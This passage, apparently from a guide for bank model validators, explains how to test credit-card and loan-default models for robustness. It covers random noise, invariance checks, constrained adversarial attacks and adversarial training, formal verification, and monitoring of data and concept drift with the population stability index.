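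With that caution, the linear model is the most stable in every column and the boosted trees are the least. Correlated noise produces figures 5% to 17% higher than independent noise because the models rely on several similar bills, and when all the bills rise together, the effects add up instead of partly cancelling. Adaptive noise cuts every figure by roughly 70% at the same nominal budget, so an examiner can learn very little from a bank's report of "robust at 5%" if it doesn't name the type of noise.

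Perturbing categories as well, with a budget of 20%, changes the order. The neural network replaces the boosted trees as the least robust of the three models, because it relies more on sex, education and marital status than the others do. When only categories are perturbed, the boosted trees are the most stable. All of these results are correct, so a validator's decision to include categories should depend on which inputs are likely to be wrong in practice. A bank whose customers often mistype their education on a form has a reason to include it.

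The boosted trees also kept the highest AUC on the perturbed data, although they and the network lost more accuracy than the linear model did. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the boosted trees are the best choice overall. That seems reasonable for this portfolio, but it rests on one dataset and a few close figures. For example, retraining both models might reverse the small gap between 0.499 and 0.521.

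### Finding the unstable clients

An average over thousands of clients doesn't show where the problem is, but each client has their own rPPV. A validator can therefore take the 10% of clients with the highest values and look for what they have in common, for example by calculating the PSI of each variable between this group and everyone else. For the boosted trees, the latest bill stood out under raw noise, with a PSI of about 1.5, and the latest payment status stood out under adaptive noise, with a PSI of about 1.6.

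For several payment variables, the PSI was infinite only because one group had no clients with some rare status. Related variables can also stand in for one another, since a client with an unusual September bill probably had an unusual August bill. The second method was therefore to train a small decision tree to predict rPPV from the client's data, and then perturb one variable at a time.

A model with a high rPPV may still be correct. Suppose the card model's predicted risk jumps from 15% to 40% when a client falls two months behind. Predictions for clients near that jump will be volatile, but the jump reflects how people behave. If instead the model predicts 12% at a bill of NT$19,000, 15% at NT$19,500 and 11% at NT$20,000, it has probably learned a chance pattern in the training data.

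To tell the two apart, Prakash and colleagues plot the average prediction against the variable and count how often it changes direction within the small neighbourhood of each client. A steep slope that keeps going one way suggests proper sensitivity, while repeated reversals suggest instability. (The paper describes the count in terms of the second derivative, although a change of direction shows up in the first.)

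For the latest bill, the boosted trees produced a jagged line with many reversals. The neural network's line had a similar shape but was smoother. For one of the earlier payment amounts, the boosted trees' line had a sharp step with reversals around it, which the paper attributes to a mixture of sensitivity and instability. Adaptive noise removed most of those reversals because it used smaller changes in that range, so a validator who ran only the adaptive test could have missed them.

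The obvious repair is to make the model's prediction move in only one direction as a variable rises, provided that makes business sense. Sudjianto and Zhang also suggest penalising complexity, dropping irrelevant variables, averaging several models, stopping adding trees earlier, or adding noise to the training data. All of these can reduce accuracy, so the validator has to repeat the ordinary tests afterwards.

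### Things that should stay the same

Invariance tests change an input in a way that should not affect the model's output. Sudjianto and Zhang give the example of a formatting change in application data. A validator might write a date in another format or swap two columns, and the predicted risk should stay the same. Rewording a prompt to a language model is a similar test.

In an invariance test, any change in the output is a fault, so the pass mark is clear. It is harder to agree on which input changes are irrelevant. Changing a client's sex is a poor noise test, for the reason Levene and Harris give, but a good invariance test for a lender that must not let sex affect its decisions.

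A model's explanation should be stable too. If a bank tells a client that a late payment was the main reason for a refusal, a trivial change in the data should not make the size of the bill the main reason instead. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores this kind of stability from 0 to 1 and treats anything above 0.8 as highly credible. On a dataset of telecoms customers, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) scored 0.979 with 1% noise and 0.920 with 10%. LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method, fell from 0.882 to 0.761. The models ranked in the same order at each noise level. The paper calls the explanations of LightGBM and of XGBoost, another boosted-tree method, unreliable from 5% noise upwards, but XGBoost scored 0.816 at 5%, which is above the paper's 0.8 threshold.

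### The missing pass mark

ArPPV has no upper limit and no value that counts as good, so Prakash and colleagues recommend it for comparing models and say it is harder to use for judging a single model. This makes it less useful to a validator who has one model to approve and no other to compare it with.

Other tests limit how much a model's performance may drop. *TRIAGE*, a scheme for assessing medical models, suggests as an example that the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, should fall by less than 5%. It perturbs one input at a time, which shows which inputs matter but misses the effects of changing several together. ValidMind's *RobustnessDiagnosis*, part of a validation tool, also compares the drop with a threshold, though its documentation describes such thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary".

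Levene and Harris try to derive the limit from the data. They increase the noise in steps of 1% of a standard deviation and, at each step, estimate the 95th percentile of the model's error across random trials. They divide this by the error without noise and plot the ratio at each step to produce what they call a robustness curve. A validator can set the limit where the error doubles, or at the "knee", where the curve begins to bend sharply upwards.

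The two rules can give very different noise thresholds. For a small network that predicts cancer deaths by year, the error doubles when noise reaches about 5% of a standard deviation, but the knee comes at 41%, when the error is almost 18 times its original size. On a breast-cancer dataset with noise in every variable, the knee is at zero, while the error doesn't double until 30%. The paper recommends the doubling rule for predicting quantities and the knee rule for classification, but this is based on only five datasets, two of which have just 31 data points each.

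They also rank the five networks with an index that compares only the shapes of the curves and ignores how high they rise. As a result, the cancer-deaths network comes first even though its error doubles sooner than any other's, while the heart-disease network, whose error never doubles even with noise of a full standard deviation, comes fourth. A bank that used the index to choose a model could pick the one that noise damages most.

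A better limit for the card model would be based on the decision the model supports. If the bank declines anyone above 21%, the client in the worked example would be accepted at 20% but declined in two of the three perturbed versions. With a cut-off of 50%, the same changes would not affect the decision. The bank can count how many clients cross the cut-off and decide how many crossings to allow. This requires no new mathematics, and a lending manager can understand the result.

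### Flat models and unrealistic noise

A model that gave every client a 22% chance of default would have an ArPPV of zero, but it would be useless. Any measure of stability favours models that respond weakly to their inputs. This may partly explain the linear model's good result in the Taiwanese experiment, since that model also had the lowest AUC. Levene and Harris warn that robustness is uninformative when a model fits the data badly. Validators should first set a minimum accuracy, then compare stability only among the models that reach it.

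Scores such as PiML's AUC under noise also depend on the assumption that the client's true outcome would have been the same after the change. This is reasonable for an extra NT$50 on a bill but doubtful for payment status, where the smallest step is a month, because a client who really was a month later would be more likely to default. As the budget grows, the assumption becomes weaker and the test increasingly penalises models for correctly changing their predictions.

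Real errors also rarely look like the bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise that most of these tests use, as ValidMind acknowledges. A supplier may record a payment in the wrong month or send a bill in the wrong currency, and neither mistake resembles a random 5% change. Medical developers have gone further in imitating real faults. Medial EarlySign's *Test 14* alters values, removes them and shifts dates. Studies in the review by Balendran and colleagues rotated, blurred and compressed medical images, changes that a badly positioned patient or a lossy file format might cause.

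There is some evidence that noise tests help people choose models that work better on new data. Zhang and colleagues chose models by their score on a clean validation set and, separately, by their scores on many noisy copies of it, then compared the chosen models on separate data. On a cervical-cancer dataset, assuming enough capacity to treat 10% of patients, the noisy method picked the better model 60% of the time and the ordinary method 27%, with ties in the rest. On a breast-cancer dataset, the figures were 52% and 20%.

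But these results are for the noise level that gave the largest advantage, which was 0.01 for the first dataset and between 0.2 and 0.3 for the second. Zhang and colleagues found no setting that worked best everywhere, so a bank could not assume that either would suit its card model. When there was capacity to treat half the patients or more, the two methods tied on the breast-cancer data.

NRTK's *Validation and Trust* page recommends its image-perturbation software for early screening and for comparing models, but not as the only evidence that a model is valid. Random testing covers only a small part of what could go wrong. With more than 20 variables, 100 random changes per client will probably miss the combination that moves the prediction most, but someone who wants a loan they shouldn't get may search for it deliberately.

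## Testing against inputs chosen to deceive the model

A loan applicant who wants to fool a model chooses carefully which details to change. Validators imitate this by searching within the perturbation budget for the change that causes the most error. The result is called an adversarial input. Even in a simple model, this search finds changes that cause far more error than random noise does.

Suppose a linear card model has 20 inputs, and a change of one standard deviation in any of them shifts the log-odds of default by 0.1. An applicant has a predicted risk of 24%, and the bank declines anyone above 21%. If a validator moves every input by a tenth of a standard deviation, up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel. The risk typically moves by less than one percentage point, and only about one random draw in 50,000 brings it below the cut-off. If the validator instead moves each input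 by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the risk, it falls to 20.5% and the bank approves the loan.

In a neural network, the most damaging direction in which to change the inputs differs from client to client. It can be found from the gradient, which measures how steeply the model's error rises as each input changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step as large as the budget allows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and moves back within the budget whenever the total change exceeds it. Boosted trees have no useful gradient because their output changes in jumps, so validators attack them with searches that use only the model's scores or decisions.

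### Writing the threat model

Before searching for inputs that deceive the model, the validator writes a threat model describing who might attack, what they would gain, what they know, which fields they can change, and how much money or effort each change would take. The answers differ between a dishonest loan applicant and a card fraudster.

| Question | Loan applicant | Card fraudster |
|---|---|---|
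| What do they gain? | A loan the lender would otherwise refuse | The value of each payment that gets through |
| What do they know? | Usually only the decision | Which payments went through, perhaps over many attempts |
| What can they change? | Stated income, purpose, amount, term | Amount, merchant, timing, device |
| What is out of reach? | Credit-bureau records, the lender's own scores | The account's history, the bank's internal risk scores |
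| What does it cost? | A forged payslip, or a smaller loan than they wanted | New devices, and stolen cards lost in failed attempts |

Researchers often assume an attacker who knows more about the model than a typical applicant does. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and gradients. Few applicants have that access, but an insider might, and testing with it gives the validator something close to a worst case. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) assumes black-box access, in which the attacker can submit any record and see its score. This is still more information than an applicant gets from a yes-or-no decision.

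Deciding which fields an applicant controls takes judgement, and two studies of loans from Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lender, use different assumptions. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that applicants cannot alter credit-bureau records. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) lets the applicant change their revolving-credit balance and the share of their credit limit in use. Many lenders get both figures from a bureau, so a bank copying the second study's threat model should check where its own data come from.

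### The test as an optimisation problem

The threat model turns into a search with limits. Write x for the applicant's real record, x′ for the altered one, y for the true outcome and f for the model. The loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's prediction moves away from the true outcome. The validator looks for the x′ that solves:

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y)

subject to

- c(x, x′) ≤ ε (the change costs no more than the budget ε)
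- x′ⱼ = xⱼ for every field j that the attacker cannot change
- every relation between fields still holds in x′

Lending Club's data contain a relation of the last type, because the loan amount, interest rate and term determine the monthly instalment. At 1% a month over 36 months, a loan of $10,000 has an instalment of $332. If the search raises the amount to $11,000, the instalment has to rise to $365, or the lender's system could reject the record before the model scores it.

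A search for inputs that maximise a credit model's loss will lower the predicted risk for applicants who will default, but raise it for those who will repay. No applicant wants a higher predicted risk, so a validator should set the search to lower it for everybody, or restrict the search to likely defaulters. Published tests often skip this step, and the omission distorts some of their results.

Kireev and colleagues measure the budget in money. Their cost function can assign a higher cost to raising a value than to lowering it, and it adds up the costs of changing several fields. They also subtract the cost from the attacker's gain. For example, if disguising a device costs a fraudster $150, the fraudster nets only $50 on a $200 payment but $1,850 on a $2,000 one. A fixed budget sets the same limit for both payments. In tests, Kireev and colleagues found that defences built on a fixed budget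 could make a model less robust against attackers who pursue the most valuable targets. A bank that doesn't know the attacker's exact costs can use a low estimate, because a model that withstands an attack at a low cost will also withstand the same attack at a higher cost.

### Why attacks borrowed from image recognition mislead

FGSM and PGD became standard in image recognition, where the budget limits how far any pixel may change. The limit is meant to keep the change invisible, so that a person would still see the same object. Kireev and colleagues argue that invisibility makes little sense as a requirement for tabular data. Nobody can say whether changing a payment from $200 to $201, or the device from an Android phone to an iPhone, is "imperceptible". Visibility may not matter anyway, because a fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past the model has succeeded even if the change is obvious.

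An image-style limit on the size of changes can therefore understate the danger by ruling out large changes that take the attacker almost no effort, such as adding $30,000 to an income that nobody checks. It can also overstate the danger, since a search that treats every column like a pixel may produce impossible inputs, such as a card that is part Visa and part Mastercard.

FraudBench tests whether it is enough to run the image-style attack and then discard any impossible records. Zeng and colleagues attacked the same models on four public datasets with the same budget, changing only how they enforced the rules. In the first protocol they ignored the rules, and in the second they discarded invalid records after the attack. In the other two they repaired each record after every step of the search, either allowing changes to all fields or locking those the attacker cannot control.

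The table shows a neural network's results on Lending Club loans and on online card payments, averaged over three runs. PR-AUC is higher when a model finds more of the defaults or frauds with fewer false alarms, and random guessing scores roughly the share of such cases in the data (0.20 for the loans). A "valid flip" is a record that satisfies the rules and changes the model's prediction.

| Protocol | Loans: PR-AUC | Loans: valid flips | Payments: PR-AUC | Payments: valid flips |
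|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.308 | – | 0.433 | – |
| Rules ignored | 0.105 | 3.7 | 0.075 | 0.0 |
| Invalid records discarded afterwards | 0.306 | 3.7 | 0.433 | 0.0 |
| Records repaired during the search | 0.105 | 2,071.0 | 0.079 | 93.7 |
| Repaired, with fields locked | 0.105 | 2,832.3 | 0.412 | 4.3 |

A validator who discarded the invalid loan records would find about four successful attacks and pass the model, even though a search restricted to valid records from the start finds more than 2,800.

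Locking fields raised the number of valid flips on the loans because it stopped the search from breaking the remaining rules. It barely changed the total number of flips, since the fields that borrowers fill in were enough to fool the model. Without locks, 73% of the flips were valid, which implies a total of about 2,830, almost the same as with locks. On the card payments, the model relied mostly on fields that a fraudster can't change, so locking them nearly ended the attack. A bank can use this result by giving less weight to what applicants say about themselves and more to what it can verify.

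The protocol also affected which model looked best. In a black-box attack on the card payments that ignored the rules, the neural network was the most robust of three models and XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, was the least. Discarding invalid records reversed that order. But the filtered scores are weak evidence of robustness to attack, since the neural network scored almost the same as it did with no attack. Zeng and colleagues did not run this black-box attack with the rules built into the search, so it is unclear from their study how boosted trees, which many lenders use, would perform against a realistic attacker.

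FraudBench has other weaknesses. On the loans, a PR-AUC of 0.105 is about as low as the measure can go at that default rate, which means that under attack the model rated nearly every defaulter as less risky than nearly everyone who repaid. The search appears to have altered good borrowers' records too, making them look riskier. The budget of a tenth of a standard deviation is also too small to change a category, because a card type stored as 1 can only fall to 0.9, and the repair step then restores it. The test therefore doesn't cover a fraudster who switches to another type of card. In one of the four datasets, only 0.17% of the records are frauds. Zeng and colleagues sampled a tenth of that dataset and set aside a fifth of the sample for testing, which left only about ten frauds in the test set. They acknowledge that three runs may be too few for such data and that the budget doesn't represent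 an attacker's costs.

Instead of repairing records, a validator can penalize broken rules during the search. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) weights each penalty by how strict the rule is, so a validator could enforce the instalment formula exactly but allow an unusual ratio of debt to income.

### Training a model on attacks

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked records, labelled with their true outcomes, to the training data. In FraudBench, it was the neural network's best defence on the three datasets with meaningful rules. On the loan data, it raised the PR-AUC under attack from 0.105 to 0.316. Clipping extreme inputs did not help, probably because changing a value by a tenth of a standard deviation rarely makes it extreme enough to be clipped.

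Niewzwaag and colleagues studied how well this training carries over from one attack to another. They tested three models on nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans and mixed 20% attacked records into the training data. Besides FGSM and PGD, they used DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and salt-and-pepper noise, which sets some fields to their minimum or maximum. The table gives the AUC of their transformer, a type of neural network. The PGD and FGSM results are almost the same.

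| Trained on | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| All attacks mixed | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Adversarial training helps most when the training and test attacks match, and training against FGSM does not improve robustness to salt-and-pepper noise. Training on a mix of attacks gives the most balanced results and barely reduces performance on ordinary data, so Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend it when a lender doesn't know what attack to expect.

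The figure of 0.980 is too good, however, because it means the model ranked defaulters better after they had disguised themselves than before. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD shift the changeable fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. Their results also suggest that the attack altered only the defaulters' records, because the undefended model classified the same share of good borrowers correctly with and without it. If so, any sign of tampering identified a defaulter. Real borrowers who go on to repay also exaggerate their incomes, so a lender should expect a much smaller gain. Niewzwaag and colleagues consider the DeepFool gain more genuine, since that attack makes only small changes near the decision boundary.

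The budget isn't realistic either. They rescaled each field to run from 0 to 1 and allowed changes of 0.1, a tenth of the field's range. The highest income in their data is $8.7 million, so a tenth of the range could be as much as $870,000, while the average income is about $74,000. They removed implausible values first, which probably lowers that figure, but even if the highest remaining income were $250,000, an applicant could add $25,000. In FraudBench the same nominal budget of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation, or about $6,000 on these incomes.

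The undefended model's AUC of about 0.90 is also worth checking, because it is very high for consumer loans and models in FraudBench did much worse on loans from the same lender. A field in the data may reveal the outcome. When Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the study on loans from Prosper, another peer-to-peer lender, the AUC without an attack was only about 0.70. The main pattern still held. The neural network's AUC fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under FGSM, and matched training raised it to 0.811, which is suspiciously higher than its AUC without an attack.

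Baviskar found a much smaller benefit from adversarial training for a neural network trained on credit-default data. PGD with a budget of 0.05 reduced the network's AUC from 0.735 to 0.658, and a budget of 0.10 reduced it to about 0.56. Adversarial training raised the AUC at the 0.05 budget only to 0.666. It improved the predicted probabilities more, cutting the average gap between predicted and actual default rates from about 0.08 to 0.03. Baviskar limited how far each field could change but did not enforce relations between fields, so some of the attacked records may be impossible.

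### Whether models are easier to attack under economic stress

A test in calm conditions would overstate models' robustness if they became easier to fool in a crisis. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) reports such an effect. The study divides Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 by the VIX, an index of how much investors expect US share prices to swing. It trains one boosted-tree model on loans from calm periods (VIX below 15) and another on loans from stressed periods (VIX above 20), then attacks both in the same way. The attack lowered the AUC by 0.045 in the calm group and 0.088 in the stressed group, a ratio of 1.97.

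The main problem is that both models had an AUC of 1.0000 before the attack. No model can rank borrowers perfectly without leaked information, so the data almost certainly include something recorded after the outcome, such as the amount the lender eventually recovered. An attack on such a model mostly measures how easily one can disturb the leaked field, yet the paper presents the perfect score as a useful control.

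The other measures don't support the headline ratio. Accuracy fell slightly more in the calm group (by 40 percentage points, against 38), and expected loss also rose more there (by 213%, against 198%). At one cut-off, the share of defaulters the model missed rose by 4.1 points under stress and 1.4 in calm periods, but the gap nearly vanished at the two stricter cut-offs. Expected loss is misleading here because Baviskar calculates it from the model's predictions. A rise means the attack made borrowers look riskier, which is the opposite of what a dishonest applicant would want.

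The attack is also doubtful. To estimate a gradient for the trees, the study changes each input by 0.0001 and records the change in output. A tree's output usually doesn't change when the input changes so little, so the estimated gradient is usually zero and gives the search little guidance. The United States also had no recession in 2014 or 2015, so the "stress" in the study is stock-market turbulence. The study's question is worth asking because more applicants may sit close to the cut-off in a downturn, but the study doesn't answer it. A bank could investigate it by checking that the model's ordinary AUC is believable, then running the same constrained search on applications from a good year and a bad one.

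### Proving that no attack exists

A search for adversarial inputs may find none because the search is weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and broke seven of them. Some of the defences had only hidden the gradient that standard attacks follow, so those attacks failed even though successful adversarial inputs still existed.

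Formal verification replaces the search with a proof that no input within the budget changes the model's answer. For the linear model with 20 inputs, the log-odds can fall by at most 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2, so an attack can lower a predicted risk of 25% only to 21.4%, which is still above the 21% cut-off. No such proof exists for an applicant at 24%, because the attack at the start of this section succeeds.

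A verifier can feed a neural network ranges instead of single values. If income may lie anywhere between $48,000 and $52,000, each unit in the first layer has a lowest and highest possible output, and the verifier carries these limits forward to the final prediction. If the final range lies entirely on one side of the cut-off, no input in the original ranges can change the decision. But the ranges grow looser with every layer, and if the final range straddles the cut-off, the verifier can't tell whether the decision could change. It must then split the problem into cases, and in common network designs each unit can double the number of cases. Baviskar's first network, with 192 such units, could have up to 2¹⁹² cases, although a verifier can usually rule out most of them in large groups. The verifier may return a proof, find a working attack, or run out of time.

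This makes the method most practical for small models with few inputs, a description that fits many credit models better than image models. But the proof applies only to the budget and rules in the threat model and doesn't show that the original decision was right. A bank could prove that no applicant can gain approval by changing their income by $2,000 and still lose money to applicants who add $30,000.

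The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in August 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove that neural networks are robust (ISO/IEC, 2023). Its title limits it to neural networks, so a bank that uses boosted trees would have to adapt it.

As part of its work on approving machine learning for aircraft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied formal methods with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, focusing on stability and robustness. Their report, *IPC Project ForMuLA* (2023), concludes that formal-methods tools need further development before they can handle large models with many inputs. The partners meant the report to inform a wider research project on approving machine-learning applications, which EASA had launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis. Numalis also describes itself,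 in EASA project slides, as an editor of the ISO/IEC standard on AI robustness.

EASA has since begun writing rules. Its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the aims of this work and ties it to the part of the EU AI Act that contains Article 15. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency published a general framework in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply it to particular areas of aviation.

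### Whether real fraudsters attack models this way

Many security researchers doubt that criminals use any of these methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites work by Apruzzese and colleagues, who could not identify any real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point and argues that the practical threat comes from simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known "real-world" cases and finds that academics staged some of them without malice. It argues that ordinary security measures would often have dealt with the risk more cheaply.

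The objection is persuasive about gradients, but the evidence applies only partly to lending. The first two papers concern systems that detect network intruders, and outsiders have little opportunity to query those systems. A lender answers every application, and a card issuer approves or declines every payment, so a patient fraudster can learn by trial and error. Successful fraud is also hard to study, because a bank that lends to someone with an invented income may record only an ordinary default. Zeng and colleagues cite figures that put worldwide card fraud at $33.41 billion in 2024, but that total does not show how the criminals got past the models.

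Validators can test simple lies first. They can take applicants the card model declines, raise each stated income by 10%, 25% and 50%, update any fields that depend on income, and count how many applicants the model now approves. This test needs no gradient and takes an afternoon. If many get through, checking payslips will probably protect the bank better than adversarial training would, because it makes lying about income harder whichever model the bank uses. The optimised search is worth the extra work for high-materiality models that rely on details the bank can't check or that allow unlimited attempts.

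## Testing on changed populations and economic conditions

A model can also fail when nobody is trying to deceive it, because different people apply (data drift) or similar people behave differently (concept drift). In symbols, the chance that a client has inputs x and outcome y is:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Data drift changes P(x), the mix of clients, while concept drift changes P(y | x), the chance of outcome y for a client with inputs x.

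Suppose a simple credit card model predicts default only from whether a client is two months late with payments. The table uses invented figures for two bad years. In one, more clients fall behind, while in the other, clients who are not late default more often, perhaps because they lose their jobs without warning.

| | Share of clients who are late | Default rate, late clients | Default rate, other clients | Actual default rate | Model's average prediction | PSI of payment status |
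|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10% | 70% | 15% | 20.5% | 20.5% | – |
| More late clients | 30% | 70% | 15% | 31.5% | 31.5% | 0.27 |
| Changed behaviour | 10% | 70% | 25% | 29.5% | 20.5% | 0 |

Defaults rise by roughly ten percentage points in both years. In the year when more clients are late, the model's predictions rise too and remain correct. In the year when clients' behaviour changes, the predictions stay the same and the bank sets aside too little money. The population stability index (PSI) compares only the model's inputs, so it detects the extra late clients but not the change in behaviour. To detect that change, the bank needs to know who defaulted, which can take a year or more.

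Real models usually lose some accuracy under data drift too, because their training data contained few clients of the types that are now common.

### Out-of-time testing

The most direct test is an out-of-time test, in which validators train a model only on applications from before a chosen date and then score later applications whose outcomes they already know. A random split puts clients from every period into both the training and test data, so it doesn't show how the model performs on a later period. The Taiwanese data can't support an out-of-time test, since every client's record covers the same six months.

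Uddin (2026), in *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking*, tested models on later transactions from a public fraud dataset of 590,540 transactions. The AUC of an LSTM, a neural network that reads events in sequence, fell from 0.9205 on the ordinary test to 0.8579 on the later transactions. The AUC of XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, fell by only 0.0017. A bank could not have predicted the LSTM's drop from its ordinary score alone. The study doesn't establish that boosted trees generally keep their performance longer, because it covers one dataset and Uddin treats it as a proof of concept that others still have to replicate.

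A single later period may be unusually mild or severe, so Sudjianto and Zhang recommend testing on several periods. Validators should also compare predicted default rates with actual ones in each period, because the AUC can hold steady while the predicted probabilities become inaccurate, as happened with the later loans in the supervision-drift study. The test covers only changes that happened between the training and test periods, so if both were calm, a good result doesn't show how the model would perform in a recession. A bank with long records could check this by training on loans from 2004 to 2006 and testing on loans from 2008.

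Sudjianto and Zhang propose using matching to find out which kind of drift lowered the score. Validators match each new client with the most similar clients in the older test data, which gives them an older group with roughly the same mix of inputs. They then compare the model's residuals, the gaps between prediction and outcome, in the two groups. If the residuals are similar, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has held, and the loss of accuracy probably comes from data drift. If they differ, the relationship has changed.

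In the invented example, matching would work in both years. When more clients are late, matching selects three times as many late clients from the old data, and the residuals for old and new clients agree. When behaviour changes, new clients who pay on time default 10 percentage points more often than their old counterparts, although the model predicts the same risk for both groups.

Real data make this harder. With more than 20 variables, the most similar old client may not be very similar, and some new clients may have no counterpart. A change in something the bank doesn't record, such as job security, will also look like concept drift, even if people with secure jobs and people without them behave as before. Sudjianto and Zhang suggest a statistical test of whether the residuals differ, but with a million clients such a test will flag differences too small to matter, so validators also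 need to look at the size of the difference.

### Measuring a shift with the PSI

While they wait for outcomes, banks can monitor the inputs. To calculate the PSI, a validator divides a variable into bins and finds the share of clients in each bin in the old sample (eᵢ) and in the new one (aᵢ):

PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Suppose the share of clients with small bills falls from 60% to 40%, and the rest have large bills. The small-bill bin contributes (0.4 − 0.6) × ln(0.4 / 0.6), or about 0.081, to the population stability index (PSI). The large-bill bin contributes the same amount, so the PSI is about 0.16. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 is stable and one above 0.25 is a major shift, so this example falls in between.

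The PSI is the sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences, one from the old distribution to the new and one from the new to the old. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another, and its value depends on which comes first. Because the PSI adds both directions, its value is the same in either order.

Sudjianto and Zhang describe the PSI as another name for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but their formulas show that the two differ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, then averages the results. In the example, the average distribution is 50% and 50%, and the divergence is about 0.02, an eighth of the PSI. Unlike the PSI, the Jensen-Shannon divergence also has an upper limit.

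The mistake could delay an alarm. The PSI reaches 0.25 when shares of roughly 62% and 38% swap places. If a bank calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence with natural logarithms and kept the alarm threshold at 0.25, the alarm would not trigger until shares of 84% and 16% had swapped.

Even a correctly calculated PSI can mislead. It is calculated for one variable at a time, so it misses a change in which late payments and large bills begin to occur together. It also doesn't account for the order of the bins. If the "one month late" and "eight months late" bins start with equal shares, moving a tenth of clients into either one has the same effect on PSI. The Wasserstein distance distinguishes the two moves because it measures how far clients have to move along the scale. A high PSI may also come from a variable that the model barely uses, or from a faulty data feed rather than a real change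 in clients.

### Four constructed populations

Validators who have data from only one period can build a difficult population from the clients they have. PiML offers four ways to do this. In the first three, the validator sets a ratio, such as 0.3 for the top 30% of the test clients.

| Scenario | How PiML selects the clients | Does the selection depend on the model under test? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst sample | Ranks test clients by the size of the model's residual and keeps the largest | Yes |
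| Hard sample | Uses two other models to rank clients by how difficult they are to predict, and keeps the most difficult | No |
| Outer sample | Measures each client's distance from the average training client and keeps the furthest | No |
| Worst cluster | Sorts the training clients into 2 to 10 groups with similar inputs, scores the model on the test clients in each group, and keeps the group with the worst score | Yes |

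The hard-sample method has the most steps:

1. Train an XGBoost model, A, on the training data.
2. Find the 30% of test clients that A predicts worst. Label them 1 and all other test clients 0.
3. Train a second XGBoost model, B, to predict this label.
4. Rank the test clients by B's prediction and select from the top.

This ranking is the same for every model under test, so a validator can compare two candidate models on the same clients, whereas the worst-sample method tests each model on a different group. However, B ranks the clients it was trained on and may have memorised some of them, which would make the selected group look harder than a future group of similar clients.

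The hard-sample method gave an accuracy of about 0.5 on the most difficult Taiwanese clients. The outer-sample results on the same data go up and down without a clear pattern. That makes sense because unusual clients aren't always hard to predict. For example, someone with an enormous bill who has always paid in full is far from average but easy to predict.

PiML's guide states that performance on the worst sample tends to decrease as the ratio rises, which seems backwards. At a ratio of 1.0 the worst sample is the whole test set, so performance should increase as the ratio rises. Suppose a model predicts default whenever the risk is above 50% and is right about 81% of clients. Every wrong prediction has a residual above 0.5 and every correct one has a residual below it, so the method selects all the wrong ones first. Accuracy is zero in the worst 10%, 37% in the worst 30%, 62% in the worst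 half and 81% overall. If the validator plots an error measure instead, it falls as the ratio rises, which also means that performance is improving.

By the same arithmetic, any two models that are right 81% of the time produce the same accuracy curve, so the curve adds nothing to the ordinary score. Validators learn more from which clients are in the group. Recent payment status had a PSI of about 0.55 between the worst 30% of Taiwanese clients and the rest. This shows only where the model's large errors are concentrated, not that the same PSI in next year's applications would halve the model's accuracy.

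PiML can also hold one variable's distribution fixed by selecting the worst customers within each bin of that variable. For example, if the bank expects the age mix of its customers to stay the same in a downturn, the validator can take the worst 20% of each age group, so that age doesn't drive the result.

The four methods also imitate different kinds of drift. Three of them, the hard sample, the outer sample and the worst cluster, group clients by their inputs, so they mostly imitate a change in who applies. The worst-sample method also uses each client's outcome and gives priority to defaulters whom the model rated as safe. Among the selected clients, people with good payment records therefore default far more often than such people usually do. This is closer to an extreme form of concept drift, and a real population is unlikely to change in exactly the way that most reduces one model's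 performance.

### How small a shift would cause a stated loss

In a scenario stress test, validators choose a change in conditions and measure its effect on the model. For example, they might assume a downturn in which a quarter of clients fall another month behind on payments and every bill rises by 10%, then run the card model on the altered records. In a reverse stress test, they choose a loss of performance and look for the smallest change that would cause it.

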